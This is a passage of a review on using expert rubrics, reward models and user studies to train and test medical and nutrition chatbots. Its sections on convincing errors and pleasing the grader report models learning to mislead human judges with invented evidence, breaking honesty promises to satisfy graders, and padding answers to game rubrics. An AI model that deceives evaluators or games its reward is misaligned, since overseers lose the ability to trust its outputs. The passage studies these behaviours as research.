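Ratings, for example from 1 to 10, are quicker to give. But two dietitians may score the same answer differently, and a score doesn't show what was wrong with the answer.

Choosing the better of two answers avoids the problem of scale. The model that learns to predict these choices is called the reward model. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, give the usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model:

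P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Here r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the expert prefers A. If A leads by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by 2, the chance is 88%. Training the reward model uses the same −log p penalty as pre-training. When A leads by 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the expert chose A and 1.31 if the expert chose B. The expert doesn't give a reason for the choice, so the reward model may learn to score long answers higher when experts actually liked the warning at the end.

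A rubric states the reasons. It is a list of criteria, each with a weight, and someone checks the answer against each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the reward as a weighted sum:

reward = Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub>c<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub>

where w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of criterion j, and c<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

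HealthBench is the best-known collection of medical rubrics. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, typically 11 for each, and GPT-4.1 checks the answers against them. Language models generated most of the conversations. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes one in which an emergency physician asks about new guidance on cardiac arrest, including how often to give certain drugs. Its rubric has ten criteria, some of which add points for content an answer should include, while others deduct points for content it should avoid.

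Gunjal and colleagues compared several forms of feedback using conversations from HealthBench. They trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, in different ways on about 3,500 of them and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training | Score on new conversations |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reward from an AI judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Rating by an AI judge that also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
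| Criteria that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

The test itself uses rubrics, which favours training with rubrics. Even so, the last three rows suggest that expert knowledge is needed more for writing a good answer than for writing the criteria. When a model had a good answer to work from, it wrote criteria about as useful as the physicians', but without one its criteria were less useful. A dietitian short of time could therefore write one careful answer and let a model turn it into a checklist.

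### Scoring a nutrition answer

Suppose someone writes that they have been vegan for two years and their fingers have started to tingle (a possible sign of B12 deficiency), and asks what to eat. Answer A is warm and detailed but never mentions a doctor. Answer B is short and blunt. The rubric and answers are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to see a doctor promptly | 5 | no | yes |
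| Explains that a lack of B12 can damage nerves | 4 | yes | yes |
| Recommends a B12 supplement | 4 | yes | yes |
| Warns that seaweed is not a reliable source of B12 | 3 | yes | no |
| Uses a friendly tone | 2 | yes | no |
| Gives examples of fortified foods | 2 | yes | no |
| **Reward** | **20** | **15/20 = 0.75** | **13/20 = 0.65** |

Answer A has the higher weighted sum, although the doctor's appointment has the largest weight. Training on this reward would make the model friendlier and less safe. Raising that weight would fix this example, but the problem would return with enough minor criteria.

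Geng and colleagues instead treat safety as a veto. Their rubrics separate main criteria, bonus qualities such as empathy, and safety violations, and an answer with fewer violations always ranks higher. They propose a training reward that works the same way:

reward = (S + αB, limited to between 0 and 1 + β) − λV

S is the share of the main criteria met, by weight. B is the number of bonuses, V is the number of violations, and λ must be at least 1 + β. Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.2 and λ is 1.2, and tone and food examples count as bonuses. Answer A meets all the main criteria and earns both bonuses but has one violation, so it scores 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. Answer B meets main criteria worth 8 of 11 points, with no bonuses or violations, and scores 0.73. Any violation keeps an answer's score at or below 0, while answers without violations score at least 0.

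A veto works only for dangers that someone has listed. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the criteria about mistakes to avoid made no difference to the trained model's score. They suggest that the language model had written these criteria poorly, because predicting the mistakes that matter takes experience in the field.

### What the training has gained

*Rubrics as Rewards* showed that rubrics can work as a training signal. In their main medical experiment, Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write grading criteria for about 20,000 questions and a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, judge the answers. On HealthBench, the trained model scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on an AI judge's direct ratings. Results were best when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, and somewhat worse when separate marks for each criterion were combined in a weighted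 sum.

*ClinAlign* involved physicians much more. Lyu and colleagues took 7,034 real medical questions, each with two answers from language models. For each question, three physicians chose the better answer, and GPT-5.1 drafted criteria based on the majority's choice. One physician then suggested revisions and another checked them. The 111 physicians worked a total of 632 hours for about $15,000, or roughly $2 per question. With physicians' help, the researchers then condensed the criteria into 119 general principles, which GPT-5.1 used to write rubrics for 16,872 further questions.

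The table shows scores for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. HealthBench-Hard is a subset of difficult conversations, and the last two columns come from a separate medical test.

| Training | HealthBench | HealthBench-Hard | Safety and ethics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 5.2 | 66.1 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.1's draft criteria | 46.9 | 21.2 | 85.3 | 39.2 |
| The drafts after physicians revised them | 51.0 | 22.9 | 81.7 | 46.1 |
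| Criteria from the principles | 51.1 | 24.4 | 80.7 | 42.2 |
| Criteria from the principles, with more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 87.2 | 44.7 |

Training with GPT-5.1's draft criteria produced most of the gain on difficult conversations, though the drafts depended on the physicians' choices between answers. The physicians' revisions added about four points on HealthBench as a whole, but the safety score was slightly lower than with the drafts. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the training improves helpfulness and safety but changes reasoning little. However, reasoning rose by 6.9 points with the revised criteria and not at all with the drafts. Without confidence intervals, it is hard to know how much of that difference is noise.

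*ProMedical* attributes gains of 22.3 points in overall accuracy and 21.7 in safety to the model that answers questions, but these figures appear to belong to the reward model. Before training, Qwen3-8B picked the better of two answers 64.3% of the time. The reward model built on it did so 86.6% of the time, a difference of 22.3 points, and the difference on safety comparisons was also about 22 points. Recognising a safer answer is a different skill from writing one. However, Geng and colleagues do report that a model trained with this reward outperformed models trained with other rewards on HealthBench and on their own test.

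Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, had language models write all the criteria. Three models proposed criteria separately, and a fourth kept only those that all three had proposed. Two medical experts rated criteria for 17 questions without knowing where they came from. They judged 99.3% of the shared criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. The researchers also changed the scoring so that a correct point earns 1, a missing point 0 and a false statement −1, whereas yes-or-no scoring treats a false statement like an omission.

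The resulting 4-billion-parameter model scored 39.0 on HealthBench-Hard, up from 6.3 and slightly above the 37.7 scored by GPT-5 Mini, one of the models that had proposed the criteria. But on an exam of difficult medical questions, it scored only 17.0%, compared with 45.1% for GPT-5 Mini. Across the five medical tests other than HealthBench-Hard, its average rose by just 0.4 points, from 53.9 to 54.3. Its score on questions about biomedical research fell from 76.4 to 71.8, and its score for following instructions exactly fell from 87.3 to 74.7. The researchers ran the training only once, so some of these changes may be chance, but the difference between a 33-point gain on HealthBench-Hard and a 0.4-point gain on the other medical tests is too large for that. The model mostly learned to write answers that satisfy a medical rubric.

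Experts played very different parts in the four studies:

| Study | Who wrote the criteria | Who judged answers in training | What experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o or o3-mini | GPT-4o mini | Physicians' HealthBench criteria served in one comparison |
| Lyu and colleagues | GPT-5.1, then physicians | Qwen3-32B | Chose between answers, revised criteria, helped write principles |
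| Geng and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | A reward model that had learned from GPT-4.1's labels | Corrected batches of 500 rubrics and judged 795 test cases |
| Zhu and colleagues | Three models, with a fourth as filter | Qwen3-32B | Two experts rated a sample afterwards |

Experts did not judge the model's answers during training in any of these studies, because there were too many judgements to make. Zhu and colleagues trained on 5,166 questions three times, with eight answers per question each time and about 11.5 criteria per answer, or roughly 1.4 million judgements. "Expert feedback" in this research therefore usually means that experts shape the criteria and a language model applies them.

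### What nutrition experts notice

None of these studies focuses on nutrition, but the HAI-Coaching data set shows what nutrition experts look for. To build it, Balloccu, Reiter and colleagues (*Ask the experts*, 2024) collected 2,448 short descriptions of food and diet problems from members of the public. Between November 2022 and January 2023, ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, wrote 40 supportive replies to each. Thirteen nutrition experts labelled the roughly 98,000 replies as safe or unsafe, and researchers later used the data to train a chatbot for a trial with users.

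The experts judged about 85% of the replies safe. Replies about mental health did worst, at between 77% and 81% depending on the type of reply. The experts' objections often concerned the person more than the facts:

- Someone taking medication for depression and anxiety had gained weight. ChatGPT suggested a diary of food and exercise, which is ordinary advice for losing weight. An expert called it very dangerous for a person in treatment for depression.
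- Someone found organic food too expensive. ChatGPT suggested cutting other spending to afford healthy food, when the person needed to hear that a healthy diet does not have to be organic.
- ChatGPT sometimes proposed rewards for keeping to a diet, a habit the experts linked to eating disorders.

Balloccu and colleagues did not ask lay people to label the same replies, so the study doesn't measure how many problems only an expert would see. But each of these replies reads like sensible advice, and checking its facts would not reveal the problem.

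In interviews, the experts also said that many of the "safe" replies were useless, which the labels didn't record. One reply suggested setting an alarm as a reminder to exercise, to someone whose problem was willpower. A developer who used these labels as a reward would teach the model that vague, harmless advice is ideal. A second label for usefulness would prevent this.

The workload probably affected the results too. Each expert labelled about 7,500 replies. The experts could also write corrected versions, but they wrote only about 600 for the roughly 93,000 replies across all the main topics. Corrections are useful, but busy experts will not supply many unless the developer asks for them on a small, well-chosen set.

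### Automated judges in place of dietitians

Using a language model as the judge saves experts time, if its judgements resemble theirs. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues tested this for dietetics and mental health in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024). They wrote 25 questions for each field and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. Ten dietitians chose the better answer to each diet question, and so did GPT-4.

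When judging answers, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Telling it to act as an expert dietitian raised this to 68%. The dietitians agreed with one another only 75% of the time, so GPT-4's 64% is closer to expert performance than it looks. But GPT-4 agreed with ten lay people 80% of the time, so a model trained on its verdicts would learn to give answers that please lay people more than dietitians.

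The written reasons help explain the difference. GPT-4 tended to treat detailed answers as clear, while the dietitians preferred short answers that a client could follow. The dietitians also objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates, and one wanted a warning about the ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. GPT-4 often missed such problems and repeated details from the answers as its reasons.

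These percentages come from only 25 questions per field and a judge from 2023, so they don't show how well today's models would do. The wording of the question also matters, because a judge asked which answer is better has to decide what counts, while one asked whether the answer tells the person to see a doctor has a specific criterion to check. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4.1 apply specific criteria, its verdicts matched the experts' 93.2% of the time. Gunjal and colleagues found that giving judges a rubric improved their choices between answers at every model size, and helped small models most.

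An automated judge can reasonably apply criteria that dietitians have written or checked, but it should not be used to set criteria without their review. It also makes sense for dietitians to judge a random sample of the answers it scores, because a systematic error in the judge would affect the whole training run.

### When experts disagree

Training with a reward requires a single verdict on each answer, but experts often disagree. The agreement figures below measure different things, so they can't be ranked. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

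| Who judged | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (Lyu and colleagues) | Which answer is better? | All three agreed on 55.2% of pairs; kappa 0.47 |
| Dietitians (Szymanski and colleagues) | Which answer is better? | 75% |
| Nutrition experts (Balloccu and colleagues) | Is this reply safe? | Kappa 0.63 to 0.77, by type of reply |
| Physicians (Geng and colleagues) | Does the answer meet the rubric's criteria? | Weighted kappa 0.88 |

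In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found little sign that disagreement comes from a few strict or lenient experts, whose marks a developer could adjust. They analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case.

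Some of that disagreement is avoidable. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked necessary information or was ambiguously worded, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. A dietitian, for example, can't say whether a high-potassium meal plan is safe without knowing how well the person's kidneys work. Adding such details to the questions should help, but it won't solve the problem, because missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

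Discussion can also help experts agree. Balloccu and colleagues' experts at first disagreed over whether "safe" meant no risk at all or no realistic risk, then settled on the second. They also disagreed so much about replies that guessed at the person's feelings (kappa 0.22) that the researchers changed ChatGPT's instructions. Agreement on that type of reply later reached 0.77. Where experts still disagree after discussion, the reward could reflect the split instead of treating a two-to-one vote as certain. On some dietary questions, the best answer may be to tell the user that professionals disagree.

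### Convincing errors

Even when experts agree, they can all be wrong in the same way, because it is hard to give a persuasive answer a low score. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. They trained it using a reward model that predicted people's preferences between chatbot answers, then asked people to judge its answers from before and after training.

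After training, people's approval of the model's answers rose by 9.4 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. People accepted 46.7% of the model's wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. The model had learned to invent or select supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions, although nobody had trained it to deceive. In a second experiment, on programming, approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little gain in correctness.

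The judges could easily miss errors. The 35 people who judged the reading questions were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and they had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. A dietitian judging a diet question, who knows the subject, might spot an invented source or an implausible dose. The model was also small and is now old.

But real expert feedback can be rushed too. The physicians in *ClinAlign* spent 632 hours, or about five and a half minutes per question. If that covers all their work, it included three choices between answers, at least one revision and at least one check, which leaves roughly a minute for each task. A physician may notice a missing warning in that time but can't add up the nutrients in a three-day menu.

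The remedy is to ask experts only for judgements that require their expertise. Software can total the nutrients, and someone else can look up the cited studies before the expert sees the answer. The developer should also measure correctness independently of the experts' approval, because if approval rises during training and correctness doesn't, the model is learning to persuade them.

### Pleasing the grader

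A model might also learn what its grader rewards and optimise for that, whatever the developer intended. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards good advice, such a model behaves the same as one that has learned to give good advice.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

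An early version of the model broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed graders reward finishing the task, and 24% when it believed they reward honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which is good evidence that this training made the model more responsive to its grader.

The versions they tested had no safety training, and the tasks had nothing to do with medicine. A released model may behave better. But Højmark and colleagues warn that further training may only teach such a model what graders reward in more situations, without changing its aim.

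A milder version of the problem has appeared in the training of medical models. With yes-or-no scoring, Zhu and colleagues' models earned higher rewards than with three-way scoring but did worse on medical tests. They also wrote longer answers, which can touch on more criteria, and false statements carried no extra penalty. Deducting points for false statements reduced the benefit of padding. For the same reason, *InclusionMed* (2026) reports length-adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 queries from clinicians.

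In nutrition, a rubric that always gives points for recommending a doctor could produce a model that recommends one to somebody asking how to cook lentils. Developers can check for this by testing the model on ordinary questions that don't call for a doctor. They can also leave some criteria out of training, such as those about iodine, and check whether the model's vegan diets improve on those as well. If the diets improve only on the trained criteria, the model has learned to satisfy the rubric but not to plan better diets in general.

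### Whether more rounds help

The loop might let a model keep improving for as long as experts keep judging, though none of the four training studies measured this. Their models wrote new answers throughout training, but the criteria stayed fixed. No expert examined the trained model's remaining mistakes and wrote new criteria for another round.

Their measurements suggest that a fixed set of criteria soon stops being useful for training. Lyu and colleagues usually stopped within 20 training steps because performance had levelled off. In Zhu and colleagues' main run, the share of questions on which all eight answers got the same reward rose from 2.8% in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third. In most of these ties every answer had full marks, so there were no differences in reward for GRPO to use.

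Training on new questions appears to help more than repeating old ones. Lyu and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 questions, keeping total computation the same, so models with fewer questions repeated them more. Scores on HealthBench-Hard rose with every increase in the number of questions, though by less at the largest sizes. When dietitians' time is limited, covering many different problems once is probably better than refining the rubrics for a few.

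A second round of expert judgement could still be worthwhile, because a trained model makes different mistakes from the original. It is also riskier than the first, since the remaining errors may be the ones that experts find convincing. To test whether it helps, a developer could keep some questions out of training. After each round, dietitians who did not write the criteria would judge the model's answers to those questions without knowing which round produced them. Recalculating menus and asking questions with known answers would check the model without depending on anyone's approval.

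## Testing the system with the people who will use it

Experts and automated judges can score a model's answers, but those answers help or harm only if users act on them. Testers therefore also have to study people using the system. In the main experiments so far, laypeople gave high ratings to answers that physicians doubted, and people who consulted capable models made no better medical decisions than people who did not.

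### Trust, reliance and calibration

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system, usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Reliance is acting on the system's answers. Researchers can measure reliance by recording a person's own decision, then showing them the model's answer and seeing whether they change their decision. People may rely on a system they say they don't trust, for instance because they can't afford a doctor.

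The aim is to widen the gap between how often users follow a model's right answers and how often they follow its wrong ones, so more trust is not always better. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user follows 72 of the right answers (90%) and 16 of the wrong ones (80%). Following the 16 wrong answers is over-reliance, and rejecting eight right ones is under-reliance. A warning that made the user follow only half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones would prevent six bad decisions but lose 32 good ones.

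Calibration is the match between confidence in an answer and how often such answers are right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measure it by sorting answers into groups by confidence and calculating

calibration error = Σ<sub>m</sub> (n<sub>m</sub> / N) × |average confidence in group m − share correct in group m|,

where n<sub>m</sub> is the number of answers in group m and N the total. If a user is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50% confident in 40 answers, of which 20 are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.

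A low calibration error does not mean that someone knows which answers to follow. In that example 56 of the 100 answers are right, so someone who gave every answer 56% confidence would have an error of zero. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

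### What people say

Many people already ask these systems about diet. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports that a quarter of the more than 5,500 American adults surveyed by the West Health-Gallup Center between October and December 2025 had used AI for health information. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, Gallup found that 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise, about as many as had asked about physical symptoms. In a smaller poll from early 2026, described in SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, 32% of adults said they turn to AI for health information.

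Only about a third of recent users in Gallup's survey strongly or somewhat trusted the accuracy of AI health advice, according to PBS's *Why so Americans are using AI for health guidance*. In Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans use AI tools for medical information* (2026), the figure was 88%. Differences in wording and answer options may explain much of this gap. For example, if a scale has a neutral middle option, undecided people can choose it instead of "trust". Whatever the reason, developers cannot use two surveys with such different results to judge whether users trust a system to the right degree.

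Gallup's figures show that many people use advice they have doubts about. Cost is one reason. HealthDay reports that 27% of recent users did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not. According to West Health, 32% of people earning less than $24,000 a year used AI because they could not pay, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Some people told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor at all, so the chatbot's advice may be the only advice they get.

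### Telling good answers from bad ones

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024, later published in *NEJM AI*) tested whether laypeople notice poor medical answers. The researchers had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer 150 questions that doctors had answered on a health website. Four physicians judged whether each of the model's answers was accurate, replying "yes", "maybe" or "no". They rated 56% of the answers high in accuracy and 44% low.

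The researchers then ran three experiments with about 100 people each. In one, participants had to say whether a doctor or a computer had written an answer, and were right about half the time, as they would have been by guessing. In another, they rated answers without knowing the source:

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthy (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
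| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants rated the accurate answers as more trustworthy than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones as about equal to the doctors'. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly. The 87% acceptance rate for answers that physicians had marked down is worryingly high.

However, an answer was labelled "low accuracy" if most of the physicians replied "maybe" or worse, so the label did not always mean the answer was wrong. The physicians also seem to have known that a computer had written the answers, which probably affected their ratings. Three of them later rated the doctors' answers, also knowing the source, and scored GPT-3 significantly lower on accuracy than the doctors. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference. Some answers labelled inaccurate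 may therefore have been better than the label suggests, in which case the laypeople were less gullible than they appear.

The study also provides some evidence on whether experts and laypeople differ. When the source was hidden, laypeople preferred GPT-3's accurate answers to the doctors', while physicians judged the two about equal. Labels affected both groups, and in the third experiment laypeople trusted GPT-3's accurate answers more when they were attributed to a doctor. Expertise therefore does not stop people from judging an answer by its source, so anyone who uses specialists as raters should hide who or what wrote each answer.

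All of these were ratings of single answers to other people's questions. The item "I would follow this advice" recorded what raters intended to do, and the study did not measure what anyone did.

### Confidence lost on the way to the user

A model's parameters contain useful information about whether an answer is right, but little of it reaches the user. Steyvers and colleagues measured this loss by comparing the probability a model gave its chosen answer with people's estimates of how likely that answer was to be right. People made their estimates after seeing the answer and the model's explanation. The 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw 40 questions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, a Google model, answered multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

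The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while users' confidence hardly separated them, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. Users were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. But the researchers had deliberately chosen questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to better performance from a model would look overconfident in this test. The AUC is a fairer measure here because it does not depend directly on how many answers are right.

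Steyvers and colleagues also varied the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Opening with "I am not sure" reduced confidence, and "I am somewhat sure" reduced it less. The researchers then simulated a system that matches its wording to the probability it assigns to its answer, by counting only the cases in which a participant happened to see the matching version. In those cases, users' calibration and discrimination were both better.

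Their decisions did not. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. So it was sensible for them to rely heavily on the model, given how little they knew about the subjects. Knowing that an answer is doubtful only helps someone who has another source to turn to, so a warning about a doubtful dietary answer should probably also say whom to ask or where to look.

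Such wording also can be no more reliable than the probability it is based on. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79 for one leading method across 30 combinations of model and task. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could cut its errors to 5% only by withholding more than half of its correct answers. A nutrition chatbot that refused to answer whenever it was unsure would therefore be safer but much less useful.

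### Whether a disclaimer helps

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. Researchers in Germany tested a stronger notice in October 2023 and published the results in 2026. They had 508 adults read a chat in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of the participants first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be poor. The notice did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. More than half of the participants failed a check on whether they remembered the notice, but excluding them did not change the result.

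In a second experiment, in February 2024, 1,059 people read the same information from either a chatbot or a scientist. They rated the scientist more trustworthy (5.64 out of 7) than the chatbot (5.11). So people do take the source into account, even though a general warning about it had little effect.

The information in both experiments was correct, so a disclaimer that reduced trust would have made the participants' judgement worse. To test whether a disclaimer improves judgement, researchers would need to show people both right and wrong answers and check whether trust falls more for the wrong ones. A notice that is the same for every answer can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The wording in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment worked better, probably because it varied with the answer.

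Another approach is to teach users what to check. Yeh, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Nutrition Care Ecosystem*, propose five questions to ask about a chatbot's claim, covering its source, the serving size, its assumptions, whether the chatbot gives the same answer when asked again, and when to consult a professional. The questions target errors that chatbots make in diet plans, but nobody has yet tested whether people who learn them make better decisions.

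### Making a decision with a model's help

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on actual decisions. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the United Kingdom read descriptions of a patient and chose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had written the ten cases and agreed on the right course of action, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

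The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. They also gave the cases directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
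| Model reads the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talks with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Participants without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition as those with one. All four groups were about equally accurate at choosing a course of action, at 43% overall, while GPT-4o on its own chose correctly 64.7% of the time.

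The first drop in the table is largely due to what people told the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the first message left out information the model needed. The person supplied more of it later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

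The second drop happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 39% were relevant, barely better than the models' suggestions. Steyvers and colleagues measured the same trouble telling good answers from bad ones, but here it led people to leave out good suggestions as well as accept bad ones. One participant justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

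Exam questions and simulated users would have missed all this. For some conditions, the models scored above 80% on exam questions while fewer than 20% of their users got the matching case right. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different cases than the human participants did.

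The participants were paid £2.25 to deal with invented patients, so people with real symptoms might take more care, or panic. The models are also more than two years old, and newer ones may ask better questions, which would help with the first drop. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that doctors treat this questioning as a separate skill. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final ones in 66 cases.

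Tests of newer systems have mostly left out the human user. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health service, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases under 16 conditions each. The service recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice shifted significantly, mostly towards less urgent care, when the case mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that people normally use the service with follow-up questions, not for a single response. The objection is fair, but Bean and colleagues' transcripts show that conversation can also lose information. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, found GPT-5.5 the best of three models on patients'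 questions about breathing problems, although all three made major safety errors.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Bean and colleagues' experiment with a model from 2026, but a registered trial listed by Syfrah comes close. Its participants judge a case unaided, then again with either DeepSeek or a search engine, so the researchers can see when the model's advice improved or worsened a decision.

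### A case of reliance, and what errors do to trust

*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, by Illingworth, summarises a case of dangerous reliance on ChatGPT. A 60-year-old man who had studied nutrition at college wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range.

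The man reportedly read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. Nobody has published the conversation, so we don't know what he asked, whether the answer was about food, or whether it included a warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, so the statement could be true and still be dangerous as dietary advice. In October 2026 Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots. None made the same mistake, but he found omissions in their answers. A single case can't show how often people act on such advice, but some knowledge of nutrition did not protect this user and may have given him the confidence to experiment.

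It also suggests how misreadings affect trust. An error can reduce trust only if the user notices it, and this man apparently noticed nothing for three months. The errors most typical of specialised science, such as a missing dose or a wrong calorie total, are hard to notice. Users are more likely to catch obvious slips, as when a chatbot in Bean and colleagues' study gave a British user the Australian emergency number. Harmless mistakes that users notice may therefore affect trust more than dangerous ones they miss.

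How people respond after noticing an error is mostly conjecture. Bean and colleagues suggest that even occasional mistakes could lead people to disregard a model's advice, and *When the Algorithm Becomes the Dietitian* (Dergaa, Ben Othman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that errors may send people back to professionals. Neither paper measured this. In a few conversations in Bean and colleagues' study, users corrected the model and carried on successfully. A developer could test this by showing a random half of users an obvious but harmless error early on, then comparing how often each half follows later answers, both right and wrong. If seeing the error reduced how often users followed right and wrong answers by the same amount, it would have lowered their trust without helping them tell the two apart.

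### Seven weeks with a nutrition chatbot

None of these experiments measured whether anyone ate better. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, did, in what they believe was the first randomised trial of language models in nutrition. It ran from May to June 2024. Participants recorded their meals in the app MyFitnessPal and used a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram that commented on their food diaries. The researchers randomly assigned them to three versions:

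- 26 people had a chatbot with fixed rules and prewritten messages.
- 27 had the same chatbot, but Llama 3 8B, a small open model, reworded its messages to make them more varied.
- 28 had the reworded messages plus counselling from a second copy of Llama 3 8B. The researchers had fine-tuned this copy on the HAI-Coaching replies that nutrition experts had labelled safe.

A user could tell the counselling model about a problem, such as eating more under stress. The model would restate the problem, offer comfort, point out something positive and suggest a next step.

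Both uses of the model had done well in earlier tests. Twenty people compared reworded messages with the originals. They preferred the new version about 65% of the time and found it more natural 72% of the time. A few noticed changes of meaning, including one message where the share of a protein goal the user had met changed from 60% to 40%. For counselling, Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models and compared their replies with the experts' reference replies. Llama 3 scored best on two of three automatic measures of similarity, and its replies read sensibly.

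Of the 87 people who started, 81 completed the seven weeks, helped by weekly gift vouchers. The table shows how each group changed between the first week and the last. Changes for the nutrients are in percentage points, and a positive number means people moved closer to their goals.

| Outcome | Rules only | With rewording | With rewording and counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
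| Carbohydrate | 2.5 | −0.9 | 6.3 |
| Protein | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
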